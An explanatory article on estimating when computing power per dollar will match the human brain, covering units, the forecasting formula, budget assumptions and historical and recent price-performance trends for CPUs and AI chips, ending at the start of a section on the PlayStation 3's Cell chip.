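# Estimating when computers match the human brain from trends in computing power and storage

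## The question, the units and the formula

Forecasts of when computers will match the human brain address the question of what year a given sum of money will buy a machine as powerful as a brain. They compare the computing power needed to match a brain with the computing power a dollar buys. Computing has become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate since the first electronic machines, so a forecaster can estimate the year by extending the trend. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote up a rough first answer in 1974 and gave a much fuller one in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The inventor Ray Kurzweil made his own version of the calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*.

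The date when computer hardware matches the brain matters more if intelligence is mostly a matter of hardware. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, described two extremes. At one extreme, the brain runs simple algorithms, and whoever first assembles enough hardware will need only a little tinkering to produce something about as good as a person. At the other, the brain's algorithms are so good that no feasible amount of hardware could substitute for them, so the date means very little. Grace thought most of the possibilities lay in between. Human-level AI would then be unusually likely, though not certain, to arrive when hardware matches the brain.

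### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. For example, multiplying 3.1 × 10^4 by 2.0 × 10^2 is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does each second. The V100, an Nvidia graphics chip, does up to about 10^14 FLOP/s (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*).

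Older forecasts, such as Moravec's, use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The original Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a MIPS. Some instructions do no arithmetic and only move a number from one place to another, so MIPS convert to FLOP/s only roughly. Grace took a conversion from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) and corrected an apparent error in its units: millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. By this formula, a 1,000-MIPS machine does about 1.1 billion FLOP/s, or about one per instruction. A machine of 100 million MIPS does about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a third of its instruction rate.

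Precision is the number of bits a machine uses for each number. Less precise arithmetic needs less circuitry, so a chip can do more of it per second. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 16.7 × 10^18 on a test that allows mixed precision. Those figures come from TOP500 (2026), which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. A speed given without its precision can therefore be ambiguous by a factor of about nine.

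A computer's speed can be given as peak or sustained performance. Peak performance is a theoretical maximum calculated from hardware specifications, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* likens it to a "speed of light" for the machine. An Intel Itanium 2 chip ran at 1.5 billion cycles a second and could complete four floating-point operations per cycle, so its peak was 6 billion FLOP/s. Sustained performance is the speed a real program reaches, and it depends heavily on the program.

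TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* gives the operation count as about (2/3)n^3 for n equations, so 10,000 equations take about 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP. The Itanium 2 would need 111 seconds for that at its peak speed, and longer in practice. The score is this operation count divided by the time taken, so the organisers rule out methods that use fewer operations.

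Linpack is a very regular problem, which makes it easier for a computer to run near its peak speed. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place in June 2026, sustained 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on it, about 80% of its peak of 2.736 × 10^18. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the data-heavy programs that scientists run, LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, under 1% of its peak.

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. Carlsmith put the price of a V100 at about $10,000, which gives 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. He put the price of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at about $1 billion for 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which gives 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar. The two results differ by a factor of 25, but they aren't directly comparable, because the V100's speed is a low-precision peak for a bare chip, while Fugaku's is close to its 64-bit Linpack score and its price covers a complete machine.

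Doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Over a decade, capacity grows by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years, and by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every year.

### The brain in round numbers

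A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, the cells that do most of its signalling. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion, which is the usual figure. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that nobody can properly justify that number and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. The dispute hardly matters here, since the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest.

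Neurons communicate by spikes, which are brief electrical impulses that travel down a neuron's axon, a long fibre that branches out towards other cells. A branch meets another neuron at a synapse, where an arriving spike can cause the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He also thought an average neuron fires only about 0.1 to 1 times a second, a lower rate than many other estimates assume, although Moravec noted that a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

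The brain runs on about 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives this as roughly 400 kilocalories a day and puts the brain at about 2% of the body's mass. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, about as much as two million brains.

### The formula

Let C be today's price-performance and R the factor by which it grows each year. After T years a dollar buys C × R^T. Let H be the price-performance at which the budget just covers a brain, that is, the brain's FLOP/s divided by the budget in dollars. The date arrives when C × R^T = H. Dividing both sides by C and taking logarithms gives

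T = log(H/C) / log(R)

which is the form in AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017). Any base of logarithm will do. If H is smaller than C then T is negative, and the date has already passed.

As an example with round numbers, suppose matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and the budget is $1,000, so H is 10^12 FLOP/s per dollar. Suppose also that a dollar now buys 10^10 FLOP/s, which is C, and that this doubles every two years, so R is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Then H/C is 100, and T = log(100) / log(1.41), or a little over 13 years.

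Suppose the brain estimate was ten times too low. H rises to 10^13, H/C to 1,000, and T to about 20 years. Correcting the error adds 6.6 years, or 3.3 doubling times, because 2^3.3 is about 10. A tenfold correction would add the same 3.3 doublings whatever the original estimate had been. This is why the method appealed to forecasters. They knew very little about how much computation a brain does, but because of the logarithm, even enormous uncertainty about the brain left a tolerable uncertainty about the date. Grace, who in 2015 took price-performance to be rising tenfold about every four years, could call a rough match between MIPS and FLOP/s "plenty of precision".

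How far an error in the brain estimate shifts the date depends on R. Two years after Grace's post, AI Impacts estimated that hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, though the longer-run rate had been tenfold every four years. At the slower rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 10 to 16 years. A slower trend also lengthens all of T, including the part based on accurate estimates.

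Errors in C affect the estimated date in the same way, though forecasters have worried about them less. LineShine's speed could legitimately be given as 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s (its mixed-precision score) or 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s (its HPCG score). The first is 360 times the second, a difference of 8.5 doublings, or 17 years in the toy example. Nobody knows which benchmark a program that thinks like a person would most resemble.

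### Whose money?

H also includes the budget, which is a judgement about economics rather than brains. Cutting the budget by a factor of 1,000 has the same effect on T as raising the brain estimate by the same factor.

Moravec's own history illustrates this best. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for the kind of supercomputer that weapons laboratories bought. He switched to a $10,000 computer in the mid-1980s and a $1,000 one in the 1990s. Meanwhile, his estimate of the brain rose from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. H therefore rose by more than eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), more than six of them because he changed his view of who would pay.

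He argued for $1,000 on the grounds that nobody would use a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any human can do. Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans. Grace found the threshold puzzling, with good reason. A $1,000 machine that lasts a few years and works 40 hours a week costs about $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that.

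The natural alternative is a machine that costs the same per hour as a worker. AI Impacts assumed that a worker costs $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years, which comes to $2.6 million upfront if the machine runs day and night. At 40 hours a week, the figure would be only about $620,000, and the estimated date would be two doubling times later.

Sandberg and Bostrom, who studied how to simulate a brain in biological detail, asked instead when a $1 million project could buy the hardware. That budget suits a research group that wants to run one brain and does not need it to make money.

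A forecaster can also drop the fixed budget and ask when the largest machine in existence will reach the brain's level. The budget then grows too, and if it grows by a factor G each year, R in the formula becomes R × G and the date comes sooner. The largest machine is no longer easy to identify, because the biggest concentrations of AI chips are not on the TOP500 list, which LineShine still led in November 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports a count by the research group Epoch AI that puts the two largest AI sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The two sites together therefore have about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, over a hundred times El Capitan's mixed-precision score,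 though the figure for the sites is a theoretical peak and El Capitan's score was measured.

The table below shows the toy example's result for each of these budgets, with the same brain and trend throughout. The last row uses the rough price of Fugaku for the largest machine and holds it fixed.

| Budget | Sum | H (FLOP/s per dollar) | When the budget buys a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | $1,000 | 10^12 | 13 years from now |
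| Research project | $1 million | 10^9 | 7 years ago |
| As cheap per hour as a worker | $2.6 million | 3.8 × 10^8 | 9 years ago |
| Largest machine | $1 billion | 10^6 | 27 years ago |

The dates span 40 years, so two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still disagree by a generation.

### Existence, affordability and thought

A headline that computers have matched the brain could mean that some machine has the estimated speed and memory of a brain, that such a machine is affordable at whatever price the writer has in mind, or that a program running on it thinks as well as a person. People often shift between these meanings, but the formula applies only to the first two.

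Moravec distinguished between when a powerful enough computer would exist and when AI researchers could afford to use one. In 1998 he judged the biggest supercomputers to be within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and he expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough. He still thought AI research would have to wait for cheap machines, because the expensive ones would be used for physics.

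Affordable hardware does not guarantee a program that can think. In the 1970s, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Carlsmith made a similar point more recently. Even if his best guess about the brain is right and someone builds a machine that could run such a mind, people would still have to create and train the mind, which he thought might be extremely hard.

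AI Impacts calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. With more efficient software, a machine could do everything a person does on less than a brain's worth of hardware, and so before the date the formula gives. Less efficient software would need more hardware, so the date would pass without such a machine.

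## How computing per dollar has grown, and what could slow it

The formula requires a value for R, the factor by which computing per dollar grows each year. Measured doubling times range from under a year to more than fourteen years, depending on the decade, the machines and the kind of arithmetic. The earlier worked example gave 13 years. It would give less than seven with a doubling time of one year, and nearly 27 with a doubling time of four years.

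Some papers give growth as a yearly percentage and others as the time it takes to grow tenfold. Doubling every two years is the same as growing 41% a year, or tenfold every 6.6 years.

### The long series

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from hand arithmetic in 1850 to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they could add. For machines from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also included memory and word size, and for later ones he used standard test programs. His costs cover owning and running a machine for 2,000 hours a year, not just its purchase price.

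Nordhaus found that the cost of a calculation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after 1944, the date he gave for a break in the trend. His yearly rates are logarithmic, so a doubling every year appears as 69.3% rather than 100%. The doubling times below follow from his rates.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Doubling time |
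|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Someone who extrapolated in 1985 from the previous ten years would have expected a ninefold gain by 1995, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period before 1980.

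The choice of test program also affects the estimated doubling time, though less. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus's index implies a doubling every 1.1 years, while WorldBench, a set of tests from the magazine *PC World*, implies one every 1.3 years.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. In the version of the chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), that number rises a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two. Moravec called the curve "faster than exponential" because its doubling time kept falling. Nordhaus, by contrast, found almost no progress before the Second World War. They may disagree partly because Nordhaus counted running costs as well as the cost of the machine, but the data on early calculators are poor, and Nordhaus warned of large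 errors before 1945.

Moravec also pointed out that as computing got cheaper, AI researchers did not get more of it for decades. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program ran at around 1 MIPS for thirty years.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series. One, from an earlier version of Nordhaus's work, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), put growth at 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Measured in MIPS per dollar, the studies agree fairly well on a tenfold gain every five to six years since the 1940s. Some of them share data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, and a later study by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber also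 drew largely on Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate dataset and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar but every 7.7 years in Linpack FLOP/s per dollar, so the estimated growth rate also depends on the unit.

Using data from about 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts found that computing per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. Grace (2017) described how hard this recent rate was to measure. Errors of a factor of a thousand in each data point needn't hide a century-long trend that covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but they can swamp a six-year trend. She found conflicting prices and speeds everywhere, and settled on the theoretical speeds of graphics chips on Wikipedia and the scores that users' computers get on the Passmark test. Both showed a marked slowdown, and she estimated the new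 pace at tenfold in about twelve years.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, are more optimistic about the same period. They allowed for new types of chip and computing rented from cloud companies, and found that costs fell fast until the mid-2010s and have fallen more slowly since. There is reasonable agreement that growth has slowed from its pace in the 1990s, but much less on when it slowed or by how much.

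### Graphics chips and AI chips

Most computing for AI now happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed them to draw images by doing the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and the arithmetic in a neural network has much the same form. GPUs are therefore a better choice for C in the formula than the processors in Moravec's chart.

In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, dividing each one's peak 32-bit speed by its price. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers had used in well-known work, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had moved towards better hardware, which would make the technology seem to improve faster than it did.

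The third doubling time in the same study, 2.95 years, is for the GPUs with the most speed per dollar in each month. Their speed per dollar grew more slowly than that of the market as a whole. Epoch AI considered a doubling time under two years or over three implausible and settled on 2.5. Earlier estimates were much further apart. In 2019, Asya Bergal found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic, though Epoch AI thought nine chips were too few to support the second figure.

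In 2026 Epoch AI used a different method, dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers had paid for them. The data covered 24 chip models from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of current figures last updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

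The growth was very uneven. From 2023 to the middle of 2024 it was only about 6% a year, because buyers were spending most of their money on the same chip, Nvidia's H100. It accounted for 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales figures. After Nvidia released its Blackwell generation, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched. Two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025.

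The 49% growth rate therefore mostly reflects one change of chip generation, though it also depends on the fitting method. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 in the two and three-quarter years between the first quarter and the last, or about 40% a year. A forecaster who uses 49% for the next decade is assuming that Nvidia or a competitor will repeat the Blackwell jump on schedule several times.

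*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025, and fits a separate trend for each precision. Peak speed per dollar grew by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% a year at 32 bits. At 64 bits, it grew by only 4.9% a year on chips with few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic.

| Source | Hardware | Precision | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
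|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, about 2011–2017 | mainly 32-bit | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for machine learning | 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU of each month | 32-bit | 3.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years |
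| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Those with few 64-bit circuits | 64-bit | 14.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | adjusted for bits | 1.7 years |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from differences in numerical precision. Nvidia's chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. Their 16-bit trend therefore includes a one-off, roughly tenfold gain in speed from the new circuits and from the tensor cores Nvidia added in 2017, which do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Epoch AI's earlier work treats tensor cores separately, and Del Sozzo and colleagues give this as one reason it found 16-bit growth of only 30% a year, compared with their 41%. At 32 bits, the two groups found nearly the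 same growth rate.

Epoch AI's 2026 figure adjusts for precision differently, by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. This correction is sensible, but it doesn't remove all of the gain from lower precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the bits more than triples the speed, so the adjusted figure still rises by more than half.

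This affects a comparison that Epoch AI makes between two Nvidia chips. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. It has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. Since 37 is about 2^5.2, performance per dollar doubled 5.2 times in nine years, or once every 1.7 years.

The 200 is adjusted for bits, however, and the increase is smaller at a fixed 16 bits. The P100 did 19 trillion FLOP/s at that precision. The B300, which is from the same generation as the GB300, does 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so it should do about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, or 118 times as much as the P100. The price rose 5.5-fold, so computing per dollar rose by a factor of about 21, doubling every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same doubling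 time for 16-bit arithmetic over the longer period.

Prices are a second source of disagreement. Del Sozzo and colleagues used prices at release, but Nvidia does not usually publish a price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate. They had no price for about a third of their chips and had to leave those out of the calculation. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers paid, which for the H100 was $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

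Even transaction prices are not always comparable. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100. But Google designs the TPU for its own use, and Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. The H20, which Nvidia could sell in China when US export rules barred better chips, gives about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Chinese buyers spent billions on it in 2024 and 2025, so trade policy lowered average performance per dollar.

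Adjusting for inflation matters less over short periods. Epoch AI's growth rate for computing per dollar is 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it, which correspond to doubling times of 1.7 and 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts for US consumer prices. A consumer price index reflects the prices of other things a buyer could have spent the money on, but nobody publishes an index for the goods that an AI company buys.

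All of these series leave out part of the cost of a working machine. Epoch AI counted the price of the chip on its card but not the server around it, and Our World in Data excludes electricity, cooling and buildings. If chips make up half the cost of a system and only they get cheaper, halving their cost per FLOP/s cuts the system's cost per FLOP/s by only a quarter. A trend for chips can therefore overstate how fast whole machines get cheaper, or understate it if servers get cheaper faster than chips.

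A forecaster also has to choose whether to use the best computing per dollar available or the average. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post from 2023, gives the example of AMD's RX 7600, a $270 gaming card with a peak of 21.4 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought at most about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a figure found by dividing Epoch AI's bit-adjusted number by 16. So a cheap gaming card from 2023 had about the same peak speed per dollar as data-centre chips sold more than two years later, and at twice the precision. AI companies still buy the expensive chips because their programs also need large, fast memory and quick connections between thousands of chips, which peak speed does not measure.

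For a forecast of a decade or more, a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years has the best support. It comes from the longest series on the relevant kind of chip, and two groups reached it using different data and methods. The estimate of 1.7 years from recent sales is compatible with that range, since its interval extends to 2.3 years.

### Smaller transistors

The best-known explanation for cheap computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a given area of chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*). Koomey (2011) shows that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, growing by a factor of about 700,000.

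Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and computing per dollar can grow faster or slower than that. It grew faster from 1982 to 2001. By Nordhaus's figures, computing power increased by 18% a year more than Moore's law would imply, because transistors also got faster and designers used them better.

The extra speed came largely from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, the capacitance halves and the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. The smaller transistor can also switch twice as often, so it uses a quarter of the power. Four of them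 fit in the area of one old transistor, so a chip of the same size can do eight times as much switching while producing the same heat.

Around 2005, engineers became unable to keep lowering the supply voltage in step with transistor size. Transistors leak some current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply as designers lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Without a lower supply voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves the energy per switch. Four times as many transistors at the same clock speed then produce twice as much heat on the same area, so designers had to hold clock speeds down and leave parts of a chip idle at any moment. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine went from about 180 million cycles a second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000 to 2006. Twenty years later, chips still run at only a few billion cycles a second.

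### More cores and fewer bits

Transistors kept shrinking after 2005, so designers used the extra ones to do more calculations at once. The chip inside the H100 has 18,432 small processors for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 of them switched on, so that spares can replace any with manufacturing defects. Such a chip is fast only on programs that divide into thousands of similar pieces, which neural networks do very well. Most of the general-purpose computers in Moravec's and Nordhaus's series did not require programs to divide this way, so some of the growth since 2005 is in computing that fewer programs can use well.

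Nvidia's tensor cores handle a narrower range of work than its ordinary cores, but do more arithmetic per cycle. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. A first-generation tensor core does 64 of each, enough to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third.

Some of the extra speed came from making chips bigger, hotter and more expensive. Nvidia's best chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of its top models rose by 23% a year. Nvidia's chips had grown almost to the largest size that the equipment can print in one piece, so the company joined separate pieces together for its Blackwell generation. Joining pieces makes a more powerful product, but it lowers the cost of each FLOP only to the extent that smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

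Lower precision made each operation cheaper. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and its 2024 generation can work with numbers of only 4 bits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often cites a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit numbers, which should account for a factor of four. The second figure also assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros the chip can skip, which gives another factor of two. Without these two factors the gain is about 130-fold, and the gain per dollar is smaller still because the B200 costs more.

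Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. Even if neural networks could tolerate going from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, the minimum, that would bring only two more doublings, or about four years of growth at the recent pace.

Forecasts can also compare unlike things. A forecaster who counts a computer's 4-bit operations has to estimate the brain in 4-bit operations too. If a brain model needed 64-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's trend would be nearly flat. Its 64-bit speed per chip peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the company has since used the space for AI circuits. AMD's best chip of 2025 does 63 times as much 64-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's.

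### How much room is left

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to k × t × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and t is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A commenter on the 2023 forum post argued that the practical minimum is closer to 100 × k × t, or 4 × 10^-19 joules, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip bits.

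Current chips are far above either figure. The B300 draws 1,100 watts and does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 2.4 × 10^-13 joules, or 600,000 times the practical minimum for one bit. The room for improvement is much smaller, because a single multiplication involves many transistors and the chip also spends energy on moving numbers around. As an illustration, if an operation erases 1,000 bits, energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 600, or nine doublings. If it erases 10,000, the factor is 60, or six doublings. At two years per doubling, that gives 12 to 18 years of further gains, though engineers would probably have difficulty achieving them well before the end of that period.

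In principle, a computer can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing information, which physicists call reversible computing. This method needs more steps and more space for the same calculation, and so far it exists only in small laboratory circuits.

Published forecasts for ordinary transistors don't go very far ahead. In the early 2020s, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the chip industry uses for planning, projected that they would keep shrinking until about 2028. A former chip designer replying to the forum post took Epoch AI's projection for GPUs to imply that silicon would stop improving in the 2030s, which he thought was too pessimistic. But he did expect the basic design of the past 50 years to become very hard to shrink, and a move to some new material or structure to slow progress for a while.

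Rising costs could limit progress before physics does. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 remark by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, the successor to a $1 billion factory of 2004 would cost about $160 billion in 2026. AI chip sales in all of 2025 came to about $196 billion, according to Epoch AI's figures. Computing can still get cheaper if each factory's output grows faster than its cost, but the market has to keep growing to pay for each new generation of factories. The AI boom has helped, with quarterly spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rising from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If that spending fell sharply, the next generation would be harder to finance, and price-performance would probably suffer some years later.

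Electricity is still a small part of the cost per operation. A chip that draws 1,100 watts uses about 29,000 kilowatt-hours in three years of continuous running. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this comes to $2,900, roughly a tenth of the price of an H100. But electricity limits how far the cost of computing can fall. If chips became ten times cheaper and no more efficient, power would cost as much as hardware, and further cuts in chip prices would lower the total cost less and less. So far this has not been happening, because Nvidia's chips have improved faster per watt than per dollar. The 16-bit performance per watt of its top models rose 55% a year.

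Power limits the total amount of computing more than it limits computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the chips' efficiency improves by 55% a year, the electricity needed to run each new batch still grows by about 60% a year. The largest data centers are already approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. A shortage of data centers with enough power would affect a forecast based on the largest existing computer sooner than one based on the computing that $1,000 buys.

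### Faster than exponential, or slowing?

Moravec's chart bends upwards, and if the bend continued, all the doubling times above would be too long. Nagy and colleagues tested statistically for this acceleration in six series, including calculations per second for a given cost, using only the machines that had set a record when they appeared. In every series they could reject a constant rate of growth, and a curve with shrinking doubling times fitted better.

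A faster-than-exponential curve fitted the data about as well as two ordinary exponentials with a jump in the growth rate between them. The choice matters a great deal for a forecast, because doubling times keep shrinking on the first curve but shrank only once on the second, perhaps when electronics replaced mechanical calculators. Nagy and colleagues had reservations about the second, because a forecaster who allows one jump has no reason to exclude another. But they acknowledged that the first must eventually break down, since it reaches infinity at a definite date. Their data come from a collection published in 2006, so the series end at about the time Dennard scaling did.

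The 2023 forum post makes the boldest case for accelerating growth. It extends a chart of Kurzweil's that begins in 1900 and finds the RX 7600 still close to the curve. Its fit puts the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years and falling, which would make computing about a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times under an exponential trend. The post argues that each technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so studies of GPUs alone capture only the levelling off and miss whatever replaces them. This argument has some support, since growth after 1985 was far quicker than the trend of the decade before would have suggested.

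Later figures don't support his curve. If price-performance had doubled every 0.93 years, it would have risen about eightfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, and more if the doubling time had kept falling. The average AI chip's price-performance rose 2.5-fold. Even comparing the average purchase at the start with the best chip available at the end, Google's TPU v6e at close to cost price, gives a gain of only 6.4-fold.

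The same former chip designer also checked the trend against a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware in different years. Starting in 1997, computing per dollar took six years to grow a hundredfold, then nine years to do so again, then eleven. AI Impacts found an earlier version of the list poorly sourced, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Nordhaus's figures also show growth slowing after 1995.

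Growth on the chart may look steady partly because the measure changes. The chart begins with mechanical calculators, moves to general-purpose computers and ends with the peak speed of a graphics card. The switch to graphics cards gives a large one-time gain, which can hide a decade of slower growth on a chart that covers a century.

Competition could also bring a large gain by reducing chipmakers' profits. Another commenter cited reports that 80 to 90% of the H100's price was profit, and estimated that removing it would improve price-performance about tenfold. Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller gain. In the year to January 2024, the company had revenue of $61 billion and spent $17 billion making and testing its products, so selling everything at that cost would have cut prices by a factor of 3.6. It would also have left nothing for the $9 billion Nvidia spent on research, which it needs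 to develop its next generation of products. AMD, which made the RX 7600, earned almost no profit that year and had little room to lower its prices.

The evidence for a slowdown since the 1990s is stronger than the evidence for any acceleration, but whether the slowdown will continue is harder to judge. Much of the growth since 2016 has come from lower precision and specialised circuits. Precision cannot be lowered much further, and nobody has shown that a replacement is ready. A cautious forecaster might therefore expect doubling times to lengthen to three years or more in the 2030s. Over ten years, computing per dollar would grow about 60-fold with a doubling time of 1.7 years, 16-fold with 2.5 years and 7-fold with 3.5 years.

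## The PlayStation 3 against older supercomputers

On 12 March 2001, Sony, IBM and Toshiba announced they would spend $400 million developing a chip for consumer electronics. They code-named it Cell and described it as "teraflop-class", meaning about a trillion FLOP/s. They said that within five years it would make household devices more powerful than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

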